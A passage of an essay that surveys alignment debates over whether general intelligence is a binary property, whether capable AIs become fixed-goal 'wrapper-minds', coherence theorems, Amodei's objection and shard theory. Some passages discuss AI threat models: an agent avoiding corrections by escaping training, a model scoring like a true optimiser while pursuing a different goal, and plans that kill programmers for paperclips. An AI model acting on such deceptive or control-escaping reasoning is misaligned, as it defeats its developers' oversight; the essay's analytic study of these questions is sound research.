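The episodes Ruthenis can examine are also a biased sample. He grants that people are not generally intelligent when they aren't concentrating, and that instincts often override their conscious decisions. People are usually concentrating when they inspect their own reasoning, so they will tend to find the general planner controlling their behavior. He attributes the lapses to the wider mind around the planner. One commenter thought he should count them as evidence that humans are not general intelligences at all.

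Neither Ruthenis nor his questioner saw a problem with extrapolating from one mind to others, but another exchange below the post suggests they should have. Ruthenis held that people can think in raw abstractions, without words, and that an inner monologue is mainly a tool for communication. A commenter knew very talkative people who claimed to think mostly in words. Ruthenis maintained that even these people do their real thinking without words, and was more than 98 percent confident that the language of thought is not close to natural language in any meaningful sense. He may be right, but his view requires him to set aside what other people report about their own thinking, and a critic could set aside his reports in the same way.

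### Whether surveys can support introspection

One commenter complained that the post "isn't based on anything", meaning that it cited posts that cited other posts, and compared it to a Jenga tower, which falls if someone removes the wrong block. If an argument depends on ten independent assumptions, each 90 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 35 percent (0.9^10). A third participant found the complaint too vague to be useful because it didn't name a weak assumption or explain what would count as a basis.

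Ruthenis had not kept a list of sources, but he hoped that citing psychological research would help "arguments-from-introspection" make sense to readers who saw them as navel-gazing. His examples included surveys in which people say that they want to make consistent decisions and not act against their past selves. He suggested that such results would be evidence that complex minds want their goals to be coherent.

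A survey of this kind would help with one link in the argument. Nisbett and Wilson thought people could report fairly well what they want, and a large sample would show whether the wish for consistency is widespread or peculiar to people who write about decision theory. But it wouldn't show what produces the wish or whether people satisfy it. The critic noted that people are bad at being consistent and have to work hard at it, and suggested that the ideal spread because it was a useful idea, without evolution selecting for it very strongly. A survey couldn't rule that out, since people who had picked up the ideal from their culture would give the same answers as people born with it.

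The g-factor, another of Ruthenis's examples, is weak evidence for a different reason, which is that it describes how people differ. If everyone had the same score on every test, there would be no g-factor, even though people would be just as capable. It also doesn't require a single general faculty, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued against Charles Spearman, who had proposed one. Suppose that a mind has 100 small, independent abilities of equal importance, and that each test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 36 abilities, so people's scores on them will have a correlation of about 36/60 = 0.6. People who do well on one test will tend to do well on the others, even though none of the abilities is general.

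The critic had asked for a widespread phenomenon in machine learning that puzzles most researchers but that Ruthenis's model predicts. Ruthenis instead answered with phenomena in human thinking, chiefly the drive for consistency, which he said shard theory would not naturally predict. Even a complete set of psychological citations would therefore not support the inference from humans to machines.

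### Language and culture as a rival explanation

Science is better evidence than introspection because anyone can inspect it, but no single mind produced it. Ruthenis himself notes that humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, cfoster0 argued that this history explains human abilities better than a special planner does.

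cfoster0 accepted that there is a threshold for universality but placed it very low. A computer with only one kind of instruction can be Turing-complete. So can a row of cells in which each cell changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Minds may have passed an equally low threshold long ago, and so may the neural networks of 1995. After that point, memory, better methods and accumulated knowledge make the difference, and none of these has to arrive all at once.

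On this account, many animals have much the same basic mental abilities as people: they remember their experiences, pursue goals, try out strategies and build abstract models. Only humans have language and the culture that goes with it, so each human generation can start from what earlier ones worked out. People once understood other animals and the universe no better than any other species did, and they came to understand them through centuries of pooled work. Suppose each generation of two equally clever species adds 1 percent to the knowledge it starts with. If one species passes everything on and the other forgets it, then after 500 generations the first will have about 145 times as much knowledge. An observer who saw only the result might conclude that its members had a special faculty.

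In one of several replies, Ruthenis said that if there were no binary property, he would expect people to generalise less well and animals to vary more in their abilities. Octopuses, for example, would regularly carry out successful plans that no human could understand. Instead, he argued, people seem able to work out what any animal is doing and why. cfoster0 answered that both theories predict this, because everything reliable works through some regular mechanism that anyone with enough time can gradually uncover.

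He also argued that if a simple and efficient general algorithm existed, programmers would have found it in the last century and would now use it for everything. cfoster0 had not claimed that the algorithm was efficient. A low threshold for universality doesn't make useful programs easy to find, just as owning a computer doesn't make it easy to write good software. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with every computable model of its surroundings, is as general as a planner can be. Yet cfoster0 knew of no great improvement from approximating it. Meanwhile, older, rule-based AI had produced proof assistants, planning programs and computer algebra, each suited to its own kind of problem.

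Ruthenis then contrasted how animals and people learn. An animal that finds a new fruit eats it, likes or dislikes it, and acquires the concept of the fruit together with a rule about what to do with it. A person can acquire a concept from a description and plan with it before encountering the thing. cfoster0 replied that animals have no language and so can't receive descriptions, and that their failure to learn from descriptions doesn't show that their planning is inferior.

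His best reply is that language itself needs explaining. He thinks it could only arise together with general intelligence, because new abstractions would be useless to a creature whose planner couldn't work with them. Another commenter partly supported him by asking why, if only culture separates humans from other animals, many more species don't have at least the culture of early humans. Humans may have started with some mental advantage. Someone else proposed that the advantage was instead human hands, which are unusually good for using tools.

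But Ruthenis then said that "only language is missing" and "language and general intelligence are missing" are synonymous, since a creature can't have one without the other. If so, the difference between humans and other animals can't be evidence for his explanation over cfoster0's. Language models, which cfoster0 mentioned, are the obvious test case because they appear to have language without a universal planner. Ruthenis answered that they only appear to communicate and their output is all reflex.

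The commenter who had asked about introspection took a position between the two, suggesting that universality might be binary but could arrive when smoothly improving qualities, such as the complexity and generality of a system's heuristics, passed a certain level. Another participant suggested a mathematical comparison. If an initial amount a produces a further ar, which produces ar², and so on, the total is a/(1 − r) for r between 0 and 1. This is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9. When r reaches 1, the total grows without limit. The threshold at r = 1 is sharp, but the total climbs steeply before r reaches it.

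The comparison fits Ruthenis's picture of a mind that becomes self-sustaining once it can build new ideas on its own earlier ones. It also shows why he needs a further argument to get from a binary property to a lack of warning. The one he gave was that existing scientific data probably already determine many undiscovered results, which a fast enough thinker could work out without waiting for experiments. His questioner pointed out that AI already speeds up AI research, and saw no clear reason why the new feedback would be much more powerful.

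### From no known counterexample to no limit

The remaining support for universality is that people have never met anything they couldn't model. Taken literally, the claim that they can model any mathematical object is false. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. There are also more sets of whole numbers than finite descriptions, so most of those sets have no description that picks them out, and nobody can think about any of them individually. Ruthenis can avoid this problem by limiting the claim to whatever a computer can model, as he does in his replies.

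It is harder to say what would count as a counterexample to this narrower claim. If scientists fail to understand something, Ruthenis can say that they haven't finished or that it needs more working memory than they have. An octopus following a plan beyond human comprehension might look as if it were moving at random. When Ruthenis said that people had seen nothing like this, one commenter asked how anyone would know.

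Even if every failure were easy to recognise, a record of success would support the claim that people can probably model the next system much more strongly than the claim that they can model any system. Suppose that people have tried to model 1,000 systems, chosen at random from everything that exists, and have succeeded every time. If all success rates between 0 and 100 percent seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of success with the next system is 1,001/1,002. The chance of success with all of the next m systems is only 1,001/(1,001 + m), which is about a half for another thousand systems and about one in a thousand for another million. The actual record is weaker evidence because scientists do not choose systems at random, but prefer problems on which they expect to make progress.

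Ruthenis could object that this calculation starts by treating universality as no more likely than any other exact success rate, when his theoretical argument gives it a special status. That is fair, but the case for universality then rests entirely on the theoretical argument, which shows only that people can run any computation on paper. cfoster0's example of sixteen-dimensional space illustrates the problem. People can't picture such a space or reliably manipulate objects in it, but they can do the algebra. If the algebra counts as understanding, a computer that does it faster may understand the space as well. If it doesn't, people have already met something they can't model in the sense that matters.

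### Language models as a test of the theory

Ruthenis made one prediction that could be checked later. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skills, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar kinds of problem. In 2023 Ruthenis held that language models had a great deal of crystallised intelligence and no fluid intelligence.

He illustrated this with a made-up variable, "vulpnftj". Told that it equals −1, a language model could work out that adding 3 gives 2, although it had presumably never seen the word before. Ruthenis suggested that training had given the model a module for equations, with a slot for the variable's name, and larger modules, with their own slots, for whole subjects such as mathematics or philosophy. In his view, the model could fill the slots in an enormous number of ways but couldn't make new modules,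 so everything it produced was an interpolation between things people had already done. He thought it less than 2 percent likely that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had fluid intelligence. He was about 70 percent confident that the training methods of the time, even with obvious adjustments, would never produce it, though he allowed that some very simple change might be enough.

In early 2025, Ruthenis still described himself in *All of Thane Ruthenis's Comments + Replies* as "bearish on the reasoning models even for math". He argued that a computer can check whether a proof is correct, but that training has no similar check for whether a framework such as category theory is worth having. He thought it obvious that language models had produced at least one scientific insight, so he now asked whether they could produce and recognise insights on their own at least as often as human scientists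 do.

The mathematical results of 2026 went far beyond what his 2023 account would suggest. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). By July Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a polynomial mapping has a polynomial inverse. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao observed that mathematicians can check the counterexample extremely quickly but would be highly unlikely to find it by brute force.

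In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how slow certain computations must be, including finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

In 2023 Ruthenis described the models' ideas as "stale" and less creative than those of an average person. That description is implausible for systems that settle questions specialists had left open for decades, and Tao's remark makes it unlikely that Fable just tried possibilities until one worked. Ruthenis could reply that newer training methods supplied what the models lacked, since he had expected a breakthrough in design. But the most obvious candidate is training models to reason at length, and in 2025 he doubted that this would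 help much even in mathematics.

He could also say that the models are still interpolating. In 2023 he warned that a model familiar with every field might make a discovery just by combining two distant ideas when no one person knew both. But much human discovery also combines distant ideas, and if all of that counts as interpolation, people may not do anything else. His 2025 question is still open, because people had already posed these problems and recognised their importance. Settling a famous conjecture doesn't show that a model can decide which new concepts are worth inventing.

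Both accounts of general intelligence are consistent with the results. On a binary view, some model acquired the missing planner between 2023 and 2026. That would fit Ruthenis's claim that only a generally intelligent system can make truly novel contributions, but he also held that any such system would be an existential threat. He would have to regard these models as existential threats, give up the claim about novelty, or argue that proving theorems in existing fields is not novel enough. Some researchers think AI has already crossed the threshold. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in Nature that existing systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

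cfoster0 could instead credit accumulated content, since the models learned from centuries of written mathematics and then had a great deal of practice. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) offers a further alternative, that general intelligence is not a unified capacity at all. A system could then be superhuman in some areas, worse than people in others, and prone to surprising errors even where it is strong. On that view, a proof of a hard theorem tells us little about what else the system can do.

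The sudden fall of famous problems fits both accounts, because steady improvement can also look sudden. Suppose that a proof needs twenty steps and that one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will succeed in about 1 percent of its attempts. At 90 percent per step it will succeed in 12 percent, and at 99 percent in 82 percent. Ruthenis sketched a more informative test in 2023. Researchers would train a model on an obscure branch of mathematics only up to some date, then see whether it could reconstruct the later discoveries in small steps, using each new idea to reach the next. If successive models got steadily further, that would favour a gradual account, and a long run of failures followed by a model that went all the way would favour a binary one. Even steady progress wouldn't quite refute Ruthenis, because he expects a newly formed general planner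 to be weak and hard to detect from outside.

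## The argument from deliberate goal pursuit to a coherent optimizer

A planner that accepts any goal needs something to supply one. In a person, hunger might supply the goal at noon and an employer an hour later. Many scenarios in which AI destroys humanity assume instead that everything the planner does serves one unchanging goal. Getting from general-purpose search to a coherent optimizer therefore takes a further argument. Some writers argue from the experience of overruling an impulse, and others from what happens to agents whose choices are inconsistent.

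### Wrapper-minds

In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist complained that people who write about alignment take for granted that an AI will have a single final goal, an outermost loop that optimizes for that goal, and no internal process that could ever change it. In this picture, the loop determines which of the AI's abilities to use, and those abilities carry out the task. If an AI that wants paperclips wins a game of chess, it does so through its chess routine, because wanting paperclips doesn't help it choose moves. A sequel, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), calls such systems wrapper-minds because the goal and its loop form a wrapper around the abilities.

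General-purpose search could be one of the abilities inside the wrapper, but nostalgebraist thinks people plan without a wrapper. He sees human reasoning as a powerful tool that works for many goals and doesn't need a fixed goal to steer it.

His main evidence is that people's goals change, often in ways they welcome. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses (a kind of disordered magnet) at thirty. A wrapper-mind that started with the child's goal would learn everything the thirty-year-old knows but still use it to serve an eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. Humans outstripped the other apes without having this structure, so rapid gains in ability evidently don't require it. He thought that machine-learning models generally lacked it too, except for systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose designers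 deliberately put a search procedure around a trained network. Even AlphaGo's network plays well without the search.

Most of this is behavioural, and anyone could check it against a person's letters or employment history. But nostalgebraist also offered himself as an example, writing that he plans and reasons in many areas of life without "running an outermost loop with a fixed goal". He has no way to observe this, because such a loop would determine which thoughts he had, and he might notice only the thoughts. One commenter, Shiroe, reported that their own values don't vary with anything in the environment, because those values give meaning to everything else. This is the opposite of nostalgebraist's report, but neither can be used to correct the other.

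Alex Turner gave a reason to distrust both. A parent may look inward and conclude that they love their child unconditionally, when they are fitting a feeling to a phrase from their culture. Asked whether they would still love the child if a machine turned the child's mind into Napoleon's (nostalgebraist's example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit), they might say no. Turner would see this answer as a more accurate description of a love that only ever operated in certain circumstances, not as a change in the parent's values.

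Someone who thinks people do have a constant goal can make the same move. In *Broad Picture of Human Values*, Thane Ruthenis described a strong intuition that humans approximately maximize one specific utility function, which stays the same across lifetimes and cultures while their behaviour and stated preferences change. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. On his account, someone who finds religion and someone who loses it are both still trying to increase their satisfaction with life. But almost any change of behaviour is compatible with a constant goal this abstract. Ruthenis doesn't conclude that people are wrapper-minds, because he thinks the planner that serves this goal is sometimes overruled and sometimes not engaged.

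### Whether other minds would build one

Vladimir Nesov, another writer on alignment, replied that nostalgebraist had conflated whether a wrapper-mind is a good description of human values with whether such minds will end up controlling the future. Nesov agreed that the description doesn't fit human values, and expected the same of AIs that resemble humans closely enough. But he thought that people or those AIs should eventually build wrapper-minds to manage the universe, since such minds are best at achieving goals and a less efficient manager would waste an enormous amount of whatever its makers value.

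If Nesov is right, human psychology doesn't settle the question of risk, which depends on whether an AI that isn't a wrapper-mind will inevitably build or become one. He expects this on grounds of efficiency, and his argument applies equally to a mind that has never introspected. But the argument assumes that the AI can give its successor the right goal. An AI with many context-dependent values would find it as hard as people do to write them down as one formula, and it could instead make exact copies of itself, a safer option that people lack.

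A commenter called lc wrote a wrapper-mind as a program of a few lines, which repeatedly queries an oracle for the action that will lead to the most paperclips and then carries it out. Quintin Pope agreed that this would work if someone already had an oracle that could pursue any goal, but he doubted that anyone would get one by training. He thought that a system that learns to pursue many goals is a system that has many goals, and that replacing them all with one would be difficult. The dispute about wrappers thus depends partly on the dispute about search, because anyone who has a planner can easily add the wrapper if planning separates cleanly from values.

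### Training on varied environments

Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argued that training itself pushes minds towards this structure. He considered any process that improves an agent in small steps according to some standard R, such as evolution or gradient descent. He argued that a sufficiently strong agent produced this way would contain an explicit representation of R and pursue only R.

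Ruthenis conceded that in many settings, working out how to achieve R is slower than following a good habit and achieves no more. A calculator, for example, works without having goals. In somewhat richer settings, a collection of shards may serve R well enough. But if training moves the agent among very different environments, some of them entirely new to it, any substitute for R that it follows will fail to achieve R in some environment, and training will correct it. Ruthenis concluded that only an agent that aims at R itself can achieve R in every environment.

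Variety matters because training on more environments is more likely to expose a flawed substitute for R. If the substitute makes the agent err in one environment in a thousand, training on 100 environments chosen at random will miss the flaw about 90 percent of the time (0.999^100), while training on 5,000 will miss it less than 1 percent of the time.

The rest of the argument is that training will make the agent pursue R single-mindedly. Some environments will give the agent very few resources or very poor odds, and it can't know in advance when it will meet one. The agents that do best in them will gather everything useful and devote it all to R. Any other goal will sometimes take time or resources needed for R, so training will weaken that goal in proportion to how distracting it is.

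Ruthenis didn't expect the process to finish. He wrote that it might "terminate at a halfway point", as he thinks happened with humans, and that real training only approximates the ideal. He later added that a varied enough environment would require more habits than the agent's memory can hold. The agent would have to produce new ones as it went, and training would shape whatever produces them so that they served R. His example was an AI trained to find cheese in a maze, which had learned to head for the place where the cheese usually was. With enough variety, he argued, it would come to pursue cheese even in a maze of unfamiliar geometry.

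None of these steps depends on what it is like to pursue a goal. But Turner objected that selecting for R needn't produce an agent that pursues R. Training may leave some network settings unchanged because they already achieve R everywhere, but that doesn't mean it moves the network towards them, just as a population can be stable under natural selection even if selection would not have created it. Training makes small changes to the existing network. A network might learn to move right whenever it detects a circle, because such moves scored well, and go on making decisions about round things without ever representing the score. Turner also saw no reason to prefer a pursuer of R to a collection of shards that wins at chess and crosses the room when each is required, since training would have nothing to correct in either.

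Ruthenis answered that a collection that succeeded in every environment would act like an agent optimizing for R, and that one that fell short would keep receiving corrections. The second claim needs a chain of small improvements leading all the way to R, and he didn't show that one exists. An agent could also stop the corrections by avoiding exploration or escaping from training.

Another critic separated the structure of an agent from what it cares about. Even if training produced a wrapper-mind, that mind might care about something merely correlated with R. If it understood its situation, it could score as well as a true pursuer of R for as long as it needed to, so training wouldn't favor either one. The critic also suspected that the argument was circular, because any counterexample could be blamed on training that wasn't varied or strong enough. Ruthenis partly agreed. He expected the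 AI's goal to be an imperfect substitute for R, which is one reason he considers such minds dangerous.

Humans are the best-documented product of this kind of process. Evolution selected for reproductive success in varied and often harsh environments over a very long time, and produced creatures that can plan for almost anything but rarely plan to maximize their number of descendants. Ruthenis counts this as a process that stopped partway. That assumes selection was pushing towards a single explicit goal, but people would look the same if it never had been. He needs other evidence for this assumption, such as a series of increasingly capable systems that come closer to having one goal.

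### Overruling oneself

Some of Ruthenis's other posts on values rely much more on what people notice in themselves. *Value Formation* begins by asking how people make sense of their urges and preferences "when we look inwards". It describes a general planner that starts out serving a mind's habits, works out what each habit is for, and combines the results into a shorter list of goals. Ruthenis suspects that people do the combining "fully consciously". In *Broad Picture of Human Values* he goes further and argues that the planner "is what we are".

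Overruling a phobia is one experience that suggests such a planner. Someone afraid of spiders may treat the fear as a value and arrange their life around it, or they may regard it as an unwanted reflex and look for a therapist. In the second case, they feel a calmer judgment override the fear. That judgment could come from a planner that governs their impulses, or it could be another desire, such as wanting to go camping with friends, that is stronger than the fear. Its calmness doesn't show which explanation is right, because some strong desires are also calm.

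In a discussion with a critic, Ruthenis reported that he could apparently work towards satisfying his urges in advance "without actually feeling them". He quoted an example from the researcher Steven Byrnes, in which someone who feels sick still orders a cake for next week. The thought of cake repels them at that moment, so a present appetite can't explain the order. Byrnes suggested that the expected pleasure may outweigh the disgust, or that the person may think of themselves as having good foresight and find that thought attractive enough to act on. Neither explanation requires a different kind of planner, because both influences operate in the present, and the person could easily mistake the second for pure reason.

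These explanations predict slightly different behaviour. If a planner made the decision with full information about the camping trip, showing the person a photograph of their friends at the campsite should not change it. If the decision depends on which influence is stronger at the time, the photograph might well change it. Nobody can tell which explanation is right by attending more closely to a single decision.

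Ruthenis's moral examples are better evidence, because they come with an argument. Someone brought up never to kill may conclude that they really object to people dying, and become willing to kill a murderer to save his victims. Someone who has always eaten pork may give it up after reading a proof that pigs are sentient. According to Ruthenis, shard theory implies that old, often-rewarded influences are the strongest. Under the theory, a taste for utilitarianism acquired last month shouldn't be able to override a childhood habit, so something other than the relative strength of these influences must have decided the matter.

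Pope had already described how it could happen without a separate planner. When people face a question that their existing values don't cover, such as which charity to support, they look for a new value that does. Classical utilitarianism is one candidate, but it also has implications for cases that the old values do cover. The old values resist being displaced, so people look for conflicts and amend the new value to remove them, which may be how they arrive at milder versions such as rule utilitarianism. On this account, the new value takes over only where the old ones allow it. Pope expected the same process in any system that can acquire values.

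The two accounts disagree about how often abstract conclusions override people's existing values. One critic was willing to bet that even philosophically minded people rarely abandon the values they had as children, and that many profess utilitarianism while making nearly all their decisions as before. Ruthenis agreed that this is true of most people but made an exception for some, such as effective altruists, who try to act on their abstract conclusions. Records of what they eat and where they give money would help settle this much more than their own statements that an argument changed their minds, since those statements are reports about the cause of a choice. Even a complete change of diet wouldn't show that an argument had overridden a strong desire, because the person may never have cared much about pork.

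The remaining first-person evidence is the wish to be consistent. Even if surveys confirmed that most people have this wish, as Ruthenis hoped, it would still compete with their other wishes. Ruthenis explains some people's attachment to moral rules by saying that they choose to stop combining their values at a certain point and accept being less coherent. If that explanation is right, other wishes can outweigh the wish to be consistent.

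Nostalgebraist draws the opposite conclusion from the same experience. People reflect on their drives, override them and make elaborate plans to thwart them, and he takes this to show that a human mind is "a system of forces" in which no part has absolute control.

### The money pump

One argument for coherence doesn't rely on introspection. It starts from an agent with circular preferences. The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap an item for one it prefers. A trader offers it three swaps.

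| The agent holds | The trader offers | The agent pays | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | $1 | $1 |
| B | A | $1 | $2 |
| A | C | $1 | $3 |

The agent now has C again and is 3 dollars poorer. If the agent began with 300 dollars, the trader can take all of it in 100 rounds. Ranking the three items from best to worst would have prevented this, because under any ranking at least one of the swaps is a change for the worse, and the agent would refuse that swap.

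Economists and philosophers have constructed similar ways to exploit other kinds of inconsistency, including Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. The other half of the argument is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, one of which is that they don't go in circles, then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Alignment writers conclude that capable agents will look like maximizers of a utility function, because they don't waste resources.

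This argument concerns preferences at one time, but nostalgebraist asked why a goal should stay fixed. Rob Bensinger, who then worked with Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended the argument in an answer to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. In his example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon and has very different goals as a werewolf. If human Alice keeps turning a switch on and the werewolf keeps turning it off, both waste effort. Human Alice might chain the werewolf up or find a cure, or the two might agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal. In each case, the instability tends to disappear once Alice is capable enough to remove it.

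The main reply is that such arguments constrain patterns of choice but don't show what produces them. Rohin Shah made this point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Any agent, even a robot that only twitches, perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it does exactly what it actually does, and 0 to all others. The victim of the money pump also maximizes a utility function if we describe it as valuing each swap at more than a dollar. To call the victim irrational, we have to assume that it cares only about the items and the money. That may be reasonable, but it is an assumption about the agent's goals, which we were supposed to learn about from the theorem.

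The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can avoid sure losses without having a utility function. Suppose an agent has no preference between a career in music and one in science, and adding a 1 dollar bonus to the music career doesn't change this. It might trade music with the bonus for science, then trade science for music without the bonus, and end up a dollar worse off. It can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This rule doesn't require the agent to decide how music compares with science, and no single utility function can represent these preferences.

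Even an agent that acts like a maximizer may have nothing inside that resembles a wrapper. Interstice, a commenter on *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, imagined a civilization of humanlike minds that bargain their way to an efficient arrangement. From outside, the civilization might behave as though it had one goal, although no member has that goal. This example does not refute a weaker claim. In answer to nostalgebraist's original question, TekhneMakre argued that an agent's actions have to add up if they are to have large effects, so an agent that changes the world a great deal will be closer to optimizing for something. He added that the step from there to a mind that keeps one goal when it reflects on itself is "very much not a theorem".

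### What Yudkowsky and Soares rely on

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares are the best-known defenders of the view that powerful AI will pursue goals relentlessly. In their texts, they argue for it on grounds other than introspection.

Yudkowsky argues from coherence in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which includes a money pump with pizza toppings. He also argues from human achievement. In a passage quoted in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, he describes how a move can win a chess game, which wins a tournament and then prize money, which pays for a rented car that someone drives to the supermarket for milk. He calls the ability to follow such chains "cross-domain consequentialism". The example concerns what people can accomplish, and an observer could follow every link. As nostalgebraist pointed out, it doesn't show that all the chains a person follows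 serve one goal.

Bensinger quoted a third kind of argument, in which Yudkowsky forecasts how pressures on an AI might shape its preferences. Developers train a system whose preferences nobody can really read, parts of the system modify themselves, and it eventually settles into "the convergent shape of expected utility". Bensinger used this to illustrate what he takes to be Yudkowsky's usual assumption, that an AI's goals start out unstable and become more stable over time because stable goals make an agent more powerful. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky argues that the danger comes from facts about the world, not from the details of any search process. If a plan that kills the programmers would lead to more paperclips, any sufficiently effective way of finding plans for paperclips may find it.

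Soares excludes introspection more explicitly. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), he argues that a system can reach distant targets in a surprising world only if it keeps returning to the target after each obstacle. He calls this wanting, but says he makes no claim about whether the system's internal states resemble human desire. His argument would still hold even if every first-person report were false. However, it doesn't show that such a system would be a wrapper-mind, because a builder may overcome every obstacle to finishing one house and then work with equal determination on a different house for someone else.

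### Amodei's objection

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, criticized this style of argument. He considered the prediction that training an AI on many kinds of task will teach it to seek power, since power helps with nearly all of them. He thought people who made this prediction mistook a loose conceptual argument for a proof. One of its hidden assumptions, he wrote, is that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a purely consequentialist way, choosing actions only for their results.

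Amodei answered this with findings about models rather than claims about people. Models learn a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from their initial training text. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas, whereas the simple theory holds that it installs a new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to derive every method from the desired result. Amodei still considers misalignment a serious risk. He expects models to become more coherent as they take on longer tasks, and he thinks some of their many strange behaviours could be both coherent and destructive. But he rejects the claim that anyone can show from first principles that this outcome is inevitable, or even probable.

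Yudkowsky objected that a paperclip maximizer isn't "focused" on paperclips in the way that Amodei's wording suggests. A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong post about the essay, quoted his reply and rejected the accusation that Amodei had attacked a straw man. Yudkowsky has a point about the number of goals. An AI might value a paperclip at 2 points, a staple at 3 and each of a hundred other products at some fixed number. It would have more than a hundred goals but a single ranking of outcomes. If forests weren't on its list, it would have as much reason as a pure paperclip maximizer to turn one into factories. "Single" and "narrow" are therefore the least important words in Amodei's description. A wrapper-mind can have any number of goals, however detailed, so long as they are fixed and it always trades them off in the same way.

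On the last point, coherence, Amodei's evidence does count against the simple theory. He notes that models show different personalities and behaviours in different circumstances. If a model weighs honesty against success one way as a tutor and another way as a programmer, its motives don't reduce to one list of points, however long. Such inconsistency in today's models is compatible with Yudkowsky's view, as Bensinger describes it, that an AI's goals are unstable at first and settle down later. The two men therefore disagree mainly about a trend toward coherence, which researchers can look for by measuring how consistent the choices of successive models are.

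## Shard theory's account of the same experience

Amodei's observation that models behave differently in different circumstances is close to what shard theorists think about people. Quintin Pope, Alex Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith set out the theory in *Shard Theory*, a series of posts begun in July 2022. They agree that people make plans, think about their own thinking and resist temptation, but deny that this requires a planner separate from the values that steer it.

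Pope and Turner's premises come from research on learning, not from introspection. According to CHAI, they started from predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs, and from reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen whatever led to them. Filan described the approach as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

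### How rewards create a shard

Turner and Pope's main example is a baby who has already learned to grab and drink any juice she sees in front of her. One day the juice is behind her, and she happens to turn around. She sees it, grabs it and drinks. The reward strengthens whatever her brain was doing just beforehand, which includes turning around. Because her brain was also representing the juice as behind her, the reward links the turn to that belief, and she becomes more likely to turn the next time she thinks there is juice behind her. After many such episodes she has a collection of links between beliefs about juice and ways of getting it, which is her juice shard. She never needs to have reward itself as a goal.

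An adult's shard is much larger. Turner imagined a candy shard as a few thousand small rules built up over tens of thousands of rewarding events. One rule makes the person reach for candy when it is in the middle of their visual field. Another makes them salivate if they hear the word "candy" when they are hungry enough. They would still value candy without the second rule, or if its hunger threshold were slightly lower.

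Turner writes a person's policy as a function π: C → A, which maps a mental context in C to an action in A. A shard is one part of whatever computes π, so it is a different kind of object from a utility function. A utility function scores outcomes, so it makes sense to ask which outcome scores highest, but a rule such as "if you see candy, reach for it" doesn't score outcomes at all. Turner therefore calls literal talk of maximizing a value a "type error", the programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing.

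### Where planning comes in

The baby's brain has been learning to predict the effects of her movements. If she predicts that a movement will bring a juice pouch into view, and making the movement leads to a reward, the reward strengthens her tendency to act on such predictions, which is the beginning of planning. A baby who keeps turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult gets neither, so rewards also reinforce settling on one course of action.

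Turner and Pope describe the settling as a kind of bidding. An active juice shard makes the baby more likely to carry out plans that lead to juice and less likely to carry out others. Turner and Pope estimated that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is, although the word "bidding" suggests little agents with wishes of their own.

Turner's later account leaves room for a powerful planner. One of his candy rules has the planner make candy a subgoal, and he refers to a "general-purpose planning API" (an API is an interface that lets one piece of software use another). He also sketches a program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing, predicts the consequences and has its diamond shard score them. It then generates five changes to the plan, adopts one that scores better, and repeats this until none of the changes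 improves the score.

A commenter was surprised because the sketch looked to them like an ordinary goal-directed planner. It also looks retargetable, since the same code would plan for paperclips if a paperclip shard replaced the diamond shard. Turner warned that the sketch left a lot out, and in his full account shards also influence which plans the agent considers. But if people work this way, he and johnswentworth disagree more about what controls a general planner than about whether one exists.

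Another defender of the theory, who debated Thane Ruthenis at length, held the more radical view that neither brains nor advanced neural networks have a separate planner. He thought planning happens when shards run repeatedly, with the output of each step becoming input to the next, much as each word a language model produces becomes input for choosing the next word. He also rejected the idea of a compact search algorithm, because he thought effective search draws on an enormous number of facts and skills.

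On this view, developers would have no planner to find and re-aim. But the loop still meets johnswentworth's definition of general-purpose search if it can turn a wide range of goals into workable plans, whether or not any part of it is a planner.

### One evening, described twice

Suppose someone is at her desk at six o'clock, with a report due on Friday, when friends text to say they are going out. She thinks for a minute and decides to keep working.

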